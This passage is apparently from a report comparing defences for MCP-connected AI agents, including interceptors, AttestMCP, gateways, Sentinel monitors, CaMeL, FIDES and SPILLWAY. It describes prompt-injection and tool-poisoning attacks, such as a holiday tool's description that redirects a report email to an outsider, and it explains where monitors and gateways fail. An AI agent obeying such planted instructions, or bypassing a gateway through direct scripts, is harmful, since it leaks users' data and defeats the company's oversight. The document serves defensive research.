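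Some code for such checks already exists. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026) provides a Go implementation, with a sample validator that rejects calls to a tool named "dangerous_tool". Model Context Protocol's *extension* interface for Python also lets an extension intercept tool calls on the server. Server-side interception is useful to the server's owner but gives users little protection from a malicious server, which controls its own interceptors.

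MCP Hangar, which says it hopes to steer the standard towards its own architecture, reports that its product already intercepted MCP traffic, applied rules and had an audit mode before adopting the proposal's terms. The hook's design therefore seems sound enough to build on, but a standard hook does not improve the filter attached to it. Neither the charter nor Degiorgio and Chan's slides report how many attacks interceptors stop.

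### The AttestMCP experiment

Maloyan and Namiot do report measurements. They analysed a version of the specification from December 2024 and identified three weaknesses:

- **Unverified capabilities.** Servers state what they can do, and clients cannot check the claim against any authority.
- **Unlabelled sampling requests.** Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. A server could present its own prompt as the user's, and none of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed the user a difference.
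- **Trust between servers.** The output of one server can influence calls to another.

To measure the effect, they ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing tests of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 that target MCP itself. They used five servers, covering files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus one deliberately hostile server. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Much stronger models have since superseded all three. For comparison, they connected the same tools to the models by direct function calls, with the same attack texts and matched delays.

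They then designed AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol, and repeated the tests with it. A certificate authority, run by a platform company such as Anthropic or Cursor, issues each server a signed certificate that lists its permitted capabilities. Each message carries a timestamp, a one-time number and a code that ties it to the server's identity. Sampling requests carry a label showing which server sent them. Data can pass from one server to another only if the user authorises it. AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the result of the certificate check. Users would not notice this delay beside the time a model takes to answer.

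| Attack type | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

With MCP, attacks succeeded more often as the number of connected servers grew. Attacks from a compromised server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only one connected and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. Sampling attacks worked on every model tested, with success rates from 58.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% on Llama.

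Separating the servers completely would stop most cross-server attacks, but it would also break tasks that need two servers. Maloyan and Namiot measured both effects:

| Separation between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCP's default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, no flow allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

They also tried instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks to 47.2%, a smaller reduction than either form of separation achieved.

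### Problems with the figures

The abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by "23-41%", but the increases in the results table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The abstract's lower figure leaves out attacks through retrieved content. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents the same results under the name MCPBench, gives the full range. It also gives an average attack success rate of 53.7% with MCP, which is the unweighted average of the three attack types that were also tested without MCP.

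The overall figures, 52.8% under MCP and 12.4% under AttestMCP, are hard to reproduce from the rows above them. If they are averages weighted by the number of scenarios, the same weights should produce both, but no set of weights does. Any weighting of the four attack types that gives 52.8% under MCP gives at least 13.8% under AttestMCP. The gap is small and may not be an error. For example, some scenarios might fit none of the four types.

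A larger problem is that AttestMCP's reported protection and usefulness probably come from different settings for the separation between servers. Maloyan and Namiot say that AttestMCP by default asks the user to approve each flow of data, and they recommend this setting because agents still complete 87.4% of tasks. They also measured that 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeed under it. Yet their results table lists 8.7% for AttestMCP, exactly the figure for strict separation, under which agents complete only 61.8% of tasks. AttestMCP's other features might explain the lower rate, but Maloyan and Namiot don't say so, and the exact match looks more like a mix-up of settings.

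Users would probably get less protection than either figure suggests. Maloyan and Namiot assume that people read every authorisation request carefully, though they acknowledge that tired users may click "Allow" out of habit. The attacks on Cursor showed that a dialog can reveal little even to a careful user. Maloyan and Namiot also did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

It is also unclear why MCP made such a difference. In both conditions, the model had equivalent tools and received the same attack texts. The paper attributes the largest increase to the lack of boundaries between servers, but direct function calls also put every tool's output into one context. The paper doesn't explain why instructions in a retrieved file worked 16.6 points more often through MCP. The result may depend on how the researchers built the two setups, and only a test with current models and hosts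 would show whether it still holds.

The protocol is meanwhile phasing out sampling, one of AttestMCP's main targets. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists sampling as deprecated since July and advises developers to connect to a model provider directly. Existing uses will work for at least another year, so the weakness remains. Servers also now send sampling requests only in response to a call from the client.

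This shows that Maloyan and Namiot were partly right. A decision in the standard can remove a risky feature from every product that follows it, which a patch to a single host cannot do. But the maintainers chose to phase out the feature instead of labelling its messages, so we can learn little from the 11.3% result for sampling about what AttestMCP would add in future.

The experiment also shows that much of the problem lies outside the standard. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP, which was half the rate with MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still got past AttestMCP to instructions in content the agent had legitimately retrieved, and say no protocol can solve this.

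### What a standard can require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that MCP cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level", which limits what anyone should expect from checks written into the standard. The specification instead advises developers to build consent screens and access controls into their own applications. It also tells them to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but leaves them to decide which servers to trust.

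Supporters of protocol checks can accept this and still have a case, because a standard can require things that it cannot enforce. An Internet-Draft on MCP security, published by the IETF, attributes several classes of vulnerability to a lack of binding security requirements in the specification. That claim is too strong for the current version, which does have some binding requirements. For example, clients must check who issued a login response when the response names an issuer. But the specification has no similar rule on planted instructions.

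Requirements work best when a test can show whether software meets them. MCP's maintainers already require conformance tests before a proposal to change the core standard becomes final. A test could send a client a tool with a bad signature and see whether the client rejects it. Other tests could check that a host passes every tool list to an interceptor and keeps the label showing which server a piece of text came from. These tests can't show whether a user understood what they approved, or whether a model gave the right weight to a label.

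*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) shows how origin labels might work. When a tool returns a result, software in the MCP layer attaches a signed label recording which tool produced it and whether the content is trusted. Material derived from an untrusted result inherits the label and keeps it if one agent passes the material to another through the same layer. If these labels were part of the standard, one company's gateway could read labels made by another company's host. A filter, a rule about actions or the model would still have to act on them.

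A change to the standard can also give developers more security work, even when it removes a weakness. Maxim Zavodchik, head of threat research at the internet company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that the July revision removed some older protocol-level risks but made critical security boundaries depend entirely on how developers implement them.

### The email to Dana under these proposals

In the attack on the office assistant, a false rule in the holiday server's tool description sends Dana's report to an outsider.

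Signed definitions don't help if the rule was there from the start. The holiday server's operator signs the description, the signature is valid, and the user approves the tool without noticing the rule. If the operator adds the rule later, the client detects the changed hash. At Sharif's higher trust levels, the client then rejects the tool by default, which stops the attack. At the lower levels it prompts the user, who has to read the new description and realise that a holiday tool shouldn't be giving rules about email.

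Signing the call itself doesn't prevent the leak. The assistant did send a message with the outsider's address, so the email server verifies the signature and delivers the report. The signature does give the company reliable evidence of what its assistant sent, which may help once someone discovers the leak.

AttestMCP's strict separation would stop the report from reaching the outsider, but it would also stop the user from emailing it to Dana, because that task requires moving a file from the document server to the email server. By default, the assistant asks the user to approve this transfer. The user wanted the report emailed, so they will probably agree unless the request clearly shows the recipient. An extra warning about the holiday server is possible in principle, but the controls Maloyan and Namiot describe apply to data that servers return, and the false rule arrived in a tool description.

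An interceptor could catch the attack at two points. One validator could scan the holiday server's tool list and flag a description that mentions email. Another could inspect the outgoing call and block recipients outside the company. That would work here, but it would also block legitimate mail to clients unless someone maintained a list of exceptions. Neither validator can check the recipient against the user's request, because neither has access to the request.

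The working group's charter leaves room for a better check because it covers model outputs and other operations that shape an agent's context, as well as MCP messages. If a host ran a validator and supplied it with the conversation, the validator would have both the user's mention of Dana and the address the model chose. It would still have to determine that the address isn't Dana's.

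## The case for gateways and monitors on the message path

A company can check its agents' messages by sending them through a gateway that it runs itself and putting its rules there, without waiting for MCP's maintainers to standardise interceptors.

The argument for putting checks in a gateway is mainly practical. Usually only a model's developer can retrain it, and a large company may use models from several developers and tools from many more. A gateway applies the same rule to all of them, and changing the rule means editing a file. It also records every call that passes through it in one format, whichever agent made the call. Microsoft argues that without a common policy layer, the controls on agents end up scattered across instructions, application code, filters and policy engines.

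A gateway's rules are also more predictable than a model. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step that decides whether an agent may call a particular tool with particular inputs at a particular time. Developers can put rules for this in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. In an internal Microsoft test of this approach, 12 of 45 adversarial prompts (26.67%) led to a policy violation. Microsoft was measuring a problem that its own product addresses, and its announcement doesn't name the model. But the argument doesn't depend on this figure, because a program that looks up a tool's name on a list gives the same answer however persuasive the text in the model's context is.

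### One gateway for four kinds of agent

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, the payments company MoonPay and its supplier Speakeasy describe a large deployment. MoonPay's security team had been monitoring AI use in the browser, but employees began connecting assistants directly to email, calendars and other internal systems through MCP. The team had no reliable list of the MCP servers in use and no record of what agents did through them.

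After a 30-day trial, MoonPay put Speakeasy's gateway between its servers and its Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini agents. The two companies report that the system covers more than 200 servers and 60,000 agent sessions. It blocks unapproved servers by default and logs the user, prompt, call and result.

If the account is accurate, a company can bring many agents under one system fairly quickly. It is less clear whether the gateway stops attacks, because Speakeasy and MoonPay give no count of blocked attacks or false alarms, and they list detection and response policies among the next steps. They advise other companies to start in log-only mode.

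Cloud providers now sell similar products. Microsoft made Azure AI Gateway generally available in November 2026, with a free tier of 10,000 requests a month, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026). Microsoft's *Azure AI Gateway is now generally available* (2026) describes the product as giving companies a single controlled path to both models and tools. This is a vendor's description, but putting both on one path is useful because model traffic contains the user's request.

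### How a gateway handles a call

Microsoft has published a detailed design for its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that can sit between an MCP client and its servers. The toolkit was in public preview in April 2026, and Microsoft lists integrations with several agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets out the checks. For the email to Dana, they would run roughly as follows:

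1. The assistant presents a session token, which by default expires after an hour. The gateway confirms that the token belongs to this agent.
2. The gateway looks up `send_email` in the company's policy. It refuses the call if the tool is on a deny list, or if the company keeps an allow list and the tool isn't on it. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway requests approval and blocks the call unless the answer is yes. It also refuses calls from an agent that has used up its quota, by default 100 calls in five minutes.
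3. It searches the inputs, including the recipient and the body, for patterns that it treats as dangerous.
4. It forwards the call to the email server or refuses it and gives a reason.
5. When the server replies, the gateway scans the reply for markers that imitate system instructions, wording that tries to give the model orders, credentials, personal data, and web addresses that seem to carry data out. Depending on the settings, it blocks the reply, redacts the match, or lets the reply through and logs the threat. Blocking is the default.
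6. The gateway logs the time, agent, tool, inputs, decision and reason, along with any approval. It keeps a separate record of the scan.

A separate scanner examines tool descriptions before the agent receives them. It looks for hidden characters, encoded text and planted instructions, and for tool names that differ by only a character or two from those on another server. It also stores a hash of each description to detect a rug pull, in which a server later changes the description.

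The default settings could cause trouble even without an attack. The specification counts email addresses as personal data, so on a literal reading the gateway would block the email server's reply, "Email sent to dana@example.com." The assistant would then get no confirmation that the email had gone out and might send it again.

The draft also rates changes to tool descriptions inconsistently. The scanner treats them as a critical threat, but another component, which compares a server's tools with an earlier snapshot, rates them as informational. An operator who watched only that component might miss an attack like the WhatsApp rug pull.

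Microsoft requires the gateway to refuse a call when a check breaks down, but that doesn't help if the checks work but have no rules to apply. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit allows every action if no policy is loaded, and that its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

They also acknowledge that the log records what an agent attempted and what the toolkit decided, not whether the action succeeded. The log would therefore not have shown the extra recipient that postmark-mcp added.

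Microsoft's announcement says that the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten MCP risks listed by OWASP, a security non-profit, including tool poisoning. But the toolkit's list of limitations says that it does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, which would include tool poisoning. Both statements can be true if "covers" means that the toolkit scans descriptions for known patterns and limits what a deceived agent can do, not that it catches every poisoned description.

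### Rules, classifiers and judges

Most of the toolkit's checks are fixed rules that compare a message with conditions written in advance. In a short example from Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies*, the agent may not run shell commands or evaluate code. It may read files in one documents folder, unless the path suggests that they contain credentials. It may query a database, unless the query contains one of four commands that delete or restructure data. It may not use any other tool. The first matching rule applies, so the rule that denies everything else has to come last.

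Such rules are fast and easy to audit. Microsoft measured policy decisions at under 0.1 milliseconds, although it expects a total delay of 5 to 50 milliseconds for messages between agents in a distributed system. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. The four forbidden database commands don't include the one that overwrites records, so an agent could still ruin a table without deleting anything.

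Microsoft also gives a sample email policy with a rule that blocks any message to a particular outside domain. Messages to any other outside domain would still get past that rule. For the office assistant, a company would probably want to allow mail to its own domain and hold the rest for approval.

A classifier is a model, often a small one, trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each message, and the gateway acts if the score passes a threshold. A classifier can detect a planted instruction even if no rule contains its wording, but its developers need training examples that resemble the traffic it will screen. Content-safety filters are often classifiers. Microsoft extended its content-safety policies to MCP tool calls and A2A messages in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026).

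A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a message along with written instructions on what to look for. It doesn't need examples of every attack, and it can apply a rule such as "send reports only to people the user named" if its input includes those names. A judge is usually slower and more expensive than a rule or a small classifier, and text planted in the message may influence it too.

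### Which check would protect Dana's report

Like an interceptor, a gateway has two chances to stop the holiday server's attack, once when the server supplies its tool description and again when the assistant calls the email tool.

| Check | Holiday tool's description | Email call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Catches wording or hidden characters on its list | Blocks recipients outside approved domains |
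| Trained classifier | May catch it, if its training included similar descriptions | Has little to find, because only the address is wrong |
| Language-model judge | May notice that a holiday tool has no reason to mention email | Can compare the recipient with the user's request, if it has the request |

The recipient rule is the most dependable of these because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But it delays legitimate mail to clients, and it fails if the outsider's address is at an approved domain. That could easily happen if the company has approved a public email service because some of its clients use it.

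A check on tool descriptions works only if the gateway reads them. The simple MCP proxy in Microsoft's toolkit inspects tool calls and passes all other messages through unchanged, including the list of tools. A company that installed the proxy without the separate scanner could stop the attack only when the agent calls a tool.

A judge given only the email call can compare the greeting, which names Dana, with the address, which may not look like hers. A mismatch is weak evidence, because many people have addresses that don't contain their names. The user's request is much better evidence, and a gateway can obtain it if it also carries the messages between the host and the model.

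In *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, Posta describes how agentgateway can have messages inspected before and after each model call and tool call. The gateway sends MCP messages to a separate policy program, which can pass, reject or change them. By default, it rejects the call if the policy program doesn't respond.

A company that routes its model traffic this way can give the judge the user's own words, but someone still has to match the model's conversation to the right tool call. The judge may also have to read the holiday server's false rule, because it is part of the same context.

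Posta is more concerned about harm that no single call reveals. An agent may have permission to read customers' personal data and permission to email people outside the company, but it usually shouldn't do one right after the other. The gateway needs a history of the session to catch this. Posta prefers to keep that history outside the agent, because software inside the agent's environment is harder to trust.

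He presents Microsoft's toolkit as a way to add such history to ordinary rule engines. But Microsoft states in its list of limitations that the toolkit doesn't connect sequences of individually permitted actions, and that policies for whole workflows are still in development. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes the toolkit's newer policy layer as stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between decisions. The host or gateway therefore has to collect the history and supply it for each decision.

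### Monitors for conversations between agents

When several agents share a conversation, one bad message can influence all of them. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes that dedicated agents watch the conversation on behalf of the others. Gosmar and Dahl first proposed this in September 2025 and revised the paper in November 2026.

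A Coordinator Agent sets the policy and distributes it to Sentinel Agents, which read the messages. Sentinels can flag, redact or block messages under this policy, or refer them to a person. When a Sentinel reports an incident, the Coordinator can change the policy, withdraw an agent's access or quarantine the agent.

Besides planted instructions, the proposal would have Sentinels catch leaks of personal data, suspicious patterns such as repeated questions about a user's location, and false statements. In one example, an agent's message gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 500 metres. The Sentinel looks up the height, flags the message and supplies the correct figure of 324 metres with its source.

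A Sentinel can stop a message before delivery if it runs as a proxy or as a companion program beside one agent. If it only listens to the shared conversation, it adds no delay, but it can't raise an alarm until the message is already on its way. For example, if the translation firm's agent sent the office assistant a misleading request, a Sentinel in front of the assistant could hold the request back, while a listener might report it only after the assistant had acted on it.

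Gosmar and Dahl's strongest reason for a separate monitor is that a single agent sees only its part of the conversation and can't detect several others colluding. A monitor works best when all the agents share one conversation, as they do under the Open Floor Protocol, the researchers' main example. In an A2A exchange between two companies, a Sentinel at one company would miss much of what the other's agents were doing.

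Gosmar and Dahl built the Sentinel, a listener for a travel-planning system with three agents, and tested it on 1,000 messages written by a language model. Half were attacks, including planted instructions, data theft and false statements. With Gemma 4 12B as the judge, the Sentinel caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless messages. The evaluation didn't test collusion.

The judge took about nine seconds per message on a laptop, while the rules took a fraction of a millisecond. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a judge on this hardware could monitor a conversation but would be too slow to approve each message before delivery. They suggest having the fast rules handle the obvious cases first.

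The judge was also much worse at classifying attacks than at detecting them. It put only eight of 50 identity attacks in the right category. A Coordinator that relied on the category might quarantine an honest agent instead of cancelling stolen credentials.

Gosmar and Dahl measured only detection, so their results don't show whether the Coordinator would respond well or whether blocking would prevent harm. They also didn't test looking up facts in outside sources. Almost all the conversations in the main test had only one message, which gave the Sentinel little chance to find patterns over time. They tested the rules and a behavioural check on 100 longer conversations, but without the judge.

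### Official caution and a proposed standard

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supports several parts of this approach. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the agency advises organisations to treat the output of every tool or model as untrusted input to the next step. It recommends checking the output's length, scanning it for forbidden keywords and planted instructions, and logging it before passing it on. The agency also recommends logging every tool call, with the exact inputs and the identities involved, because many MCP products record little or nothing.

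For outbound traffic, the NSA recommends either a filtering proxy, which limits the outside addresses MCP software can reach, or a data-loss-prevention product, which searches outgoing data for sensitive material. Both are established network tools that don't need to parse MCP, so they could catch some uploads that don't pass through an MCP gateway.

The agency is less confident about gateways that do understand the protocol. It writes that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing" and may offer partial protection. It advises caution in using them, especially with sensitive data, though companies that handle such data have the most reason to want a gateway. More products have become available since May, but that doesn't show how well they detect attacks.

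Gateways also lack a common definition of what they should do. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) surveyed 12 MCP intermediaries in early 2026 and found that no two were interchangeable without changes to the client's or server's configuration. A company that adopts a gateway to avoid waiting for a standard may therefore find it hard to switch vendors later.

Gaikwad proposes common requirements in an Internet-Draft dated August 2026, which expires on 14 February 2027. The draft is an individual submission by an independent author, not a standard or the product of an IETF working group. It defines seven kinds of proxy. A relay passes messages on without interpreting them, a forward proxy is knowingly used by the client, and a reverse proxy looks to the client like the server. A transparent proxy intercepts traffic on the network. The other three guard a single server,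 connect several proxies, or translate between MCP and other formats. These distinctions are useful to buyers because vendors can fairly sell a relay as an MCP proxy even though it inspects nothing.

The draft would require any proxy that enforces policy to log its decisions. It would also forbid a proxy from automatically repeating a call that may have side effects, unless the tool is marked as safe to repeat. This rule would stop a gateway from emailing Dana twice because the tool's first reply was lost.

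Inspecting traffic also creates security risks. A transparent proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic before it can read the headers or the body, and the client has to trust a certificate authority that makes this possible. Gaikwad also recommends that proxies hold the credentials for the servers behind them, so that agents never see the credentials. This protects the credentials from a deceived agent but makes the gateway a more valuable target. Attackers already target LiteLLM, a similar program for model traffic.

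## The case for controlling actions and data flow outside the protocol

An MCP gateway can check the email to Dana only if the assistant sends it through MCP, so the assistant could bypass the check by writing a script that contacts the company's mail system directly.

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that a protocol is the wrong place for the binding decision on whether an agent's action goes ahead. MCP and A2A define how software forms and delivers a message, and their role ends when the receiving program accepts it. The harm comes later, when the program sends the email or transfers the money, and neither the protocols nor ordinary access control requires a decision about that particular action first.

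The argument is stronger against relying on a protocol alone than against using gateways. A gateway that holds a call for approval prevents the email from being sent, as long as the email is sent through it. Faramesh itself can run as a proxy.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the program around a model should separate instructions from data, because the model can't do so reliably. They draw on the fix for SQL injection, which worked by separating queries from input rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this principle.

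### Faramesh: a signed approval for each action

Faramesh is a product of Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs. It would handle the email to Dana in four steps:

1. It converts the proposed call into a standard record of who is acting, on which system, with what operation, resource and inputs, and how much the action could affect. It leaves out the model's explanation. Differently worded requests for the same action should produce the same record, and a hash of the record identifies the action.
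2. It evaluates a fixed function of three inputs: the action, the company's policy and the current state of the system, such as how much the agent has already spent. The answer is permit, defer or deny, and the same inputs always give the same answer.
3. If the answer is defer, the action waits, perhaps for a manager. The manager's approval becomes part of the state, and Faramesh evaluates the action again.
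4. If the answer is permit, Faramesh issues a signed approval tied to the hash. The tool refuses any action that arrives without a matching approval.

If the policy is missing or the evaluation fails, the action does not run. The log records each decision with the policy version and a fingerprint of the state, so a company can work out, without rerunning the agent, which of last month's emails a new rule would have stopped.

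Faramesh's reliability depends on what the conversion in the first step discards. In Fatmi's email example, a message with a trailing space produces the same record as one without it, which is harmless. If the conversion dropped the blind-copy field, however, Faramesh could approve an email without checking its blind-copied recipients, and the mail system could still send it to them.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single Apple M1 computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. Ten thousand repetitions of one action all produced the same hash, and a million duplicate requests never made an action run twice. Fatmi also tried to bypass the check by calling tools directly, switching software libraries and reusing old approvals, with 10,000 attempts for each method, and none succeeded.

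That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for "coverage", which Fatmi defines as one minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid approval. The paper reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by that definition means about seven attempts in 10,000 led to an unapproved action. It attributes the gap to deliberately faulty requests in the test, but those requests should have failed too.

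The tests also used tools that Fatmi had set up to require approvals. They show that the mechanism is fast and works with tools set up this way, but they did not measure how often a deceived agent causes harm under a realistic policy. Fatmi explicitly excludes judging whether the agent's intent is right, arguing that this would make decisions unpredictable. Faramesh can therefore approve an email that nobody asked for.

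### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Data-flow control gives the check some of the missing context by recording where each piece of data came from. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send the third-quarter report to Dana, whose address is in the latest meeting notes. A first model, which reads the user's request but none of the notes, writes a short program along these lines:

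```
notes   = get_latest_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Dana's email address", notes)
report  = get_document("third-quarter report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the second line, it passes the notes to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The interpreter records that this address came from the notes. Before it calls `send_email`, it checks the company's policy, which might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. If the address doesn't, the system can ask the user to approve the email.

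Because the first model writes the plan before the second model reads the notes, an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, but it could still make the second model return the wrong address. An earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, had this flaw, and CaMeL's record of where data came from is meant to fix it.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

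In later tests, CaMeL caused a larger loss of completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the users' tasks (37.5%) on each of two models, about half its rate with the policies off. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that a program refined against each defended agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

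Banking is a hard case because many tasks require the agent to read a bill or letter and act on it. The account number then comes from untrusted data even when the bill is genuine, so a strict policy blocks legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses each step as it goes instead of writing a whole program first. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

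When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled with the restrictions of both. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read the first source and Ben, Carla and Dana the second, only Ben and Carla may read the combination.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it, and optionally its inputs, came from trusted data. A second rule allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it.

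Under the first rule alone, an agent would lose most of its usefulness as soon as it read an outside email, because everything it proposed afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can attach the text to a message without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also ask a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A company may choose to let the agent act on the answer, since a yes or no can hardly carry a planted instruction.

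Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them.) The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows what the checks cost:

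| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables. Better models probably won't recover all the lost tasks, because the policy forbade some of them.

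The security score was perfect partly because the researchers labeled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a real company has no list of the attacks it will face and has to guess which fields an attacker could write to.

### What the guarantees cover

Supporters value these systems mainly for their guarantees, which a filter that judges message text can't offer. The guarantees are narrower than the phrase "secure by design" might suggest.

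FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't pass directly into a place where an outsider may read it. The agent's choices can still reveal something about that data. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance by receiving an email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost all outgoing messages after the agent had read something secret.

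CaMeL tries to track such indirect flows, but its developers did not prove that it catches them all. Garby and colleagues found that it can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. They also found that its mechanism for retrying failed programs runs outside the tracking, so repeated attempts can leak a secret bit by bit.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A computer-checked proof shows that secret data can't change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, and that untrusted data can't change the probabilities of trusted results. The proof doesn't consider whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, unless the program uses an explicit override called `endorse`, which marks untrusted data as trusted.

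Many useful tasks need that override. An agent built in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the agent blocked this attack but also failed some legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues calculated that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool or file that the agent's plan would never include. Planning before reading generally defeats those attacks without any labels.

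All these guarantees rest on further assumptions:

- **The labels are right.** If someone marks a supplier's text as trusted, the system will act on it.
- **The policies are right.** A policy that allows mail to any address will allow mail to an attacker.
- **The plan is right.** If the planning model misunderstands the request and chooses the wrong Dana, the interpreter carries out the mistake.
- **The user's request is trustworthy.** A user who pastes in text from a web page can bring an attacker's instructions with it.

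FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which puts tool poisoning outside its guarantee.

### Checking only the destination

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) drops the plan and mainly checks where an action goes, to reduce the loss of useful work. The system accepts a recipient the user named. It also accepts one that a reading tool returned in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender, unless the same address appears in free text. An address that appears only in the body of a document fails this test.

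If the user asked for the report to go to the address in the meeting notes, SPILLWAY would therefore refuse at first to send the email. A fixed rule for such delegated tasks may then allow it. Otherwise, a second model judges whether the user's request implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this content. If either answer is no, SPILLWAY still refuses.

In tests of SPILLWAY with three models, no standard AgentDojo attack redirected an action. SPILLWAY also completed more tasks under attack, on average, than the other defences in the comparison. However, one of its components deletes text that matches the template of those attacks, so the result is partly a test of a rule written for them. Attacks from a model trained to produce them had an average success rate below 1%.

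The judge is a weak point. When Lim and colleagues turned off the component that deletes suspicious text, the judge approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. The guarantee for the destination check also holds only if attackers can write nothing but free text. An attacker can get an address into the sender field by emailing the user from it, a case the researchers treat as a separate stress test.

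### The email to Dana

Data-flow control works very well when the instruction to redirect Dana's report is hidden in the report itself, because neither CaMeL nor FIDES has to recognise the attack. CaMeL's planner chooses the recipient before any model reads the report, and FIDES attaches the report without showing its text to the planner.

The attack from the holiday server is harder to stop because the false rule is in a tool description. CaMeL's planner needs information about its tools, so it may read the rule and write the outsider's address into the program. The interpreter would then probably treat the address as part of a trusted plan. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted by default.

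A company could label the holiday tool's description as untrusted. FIDES applies the labels of all the tool descriptions to whatever the model proposes after reading them, so this would stop the leak, but also every other email while the holiday server was connected. The rule about readers is more useful here. If the report's label lists only Dana and her colleagues as readers, FIDES can block sending it to the outsider even though the planner has been deceived. Unlike a general ban on outside recipients, this would still let the assistant email other documents to clients.

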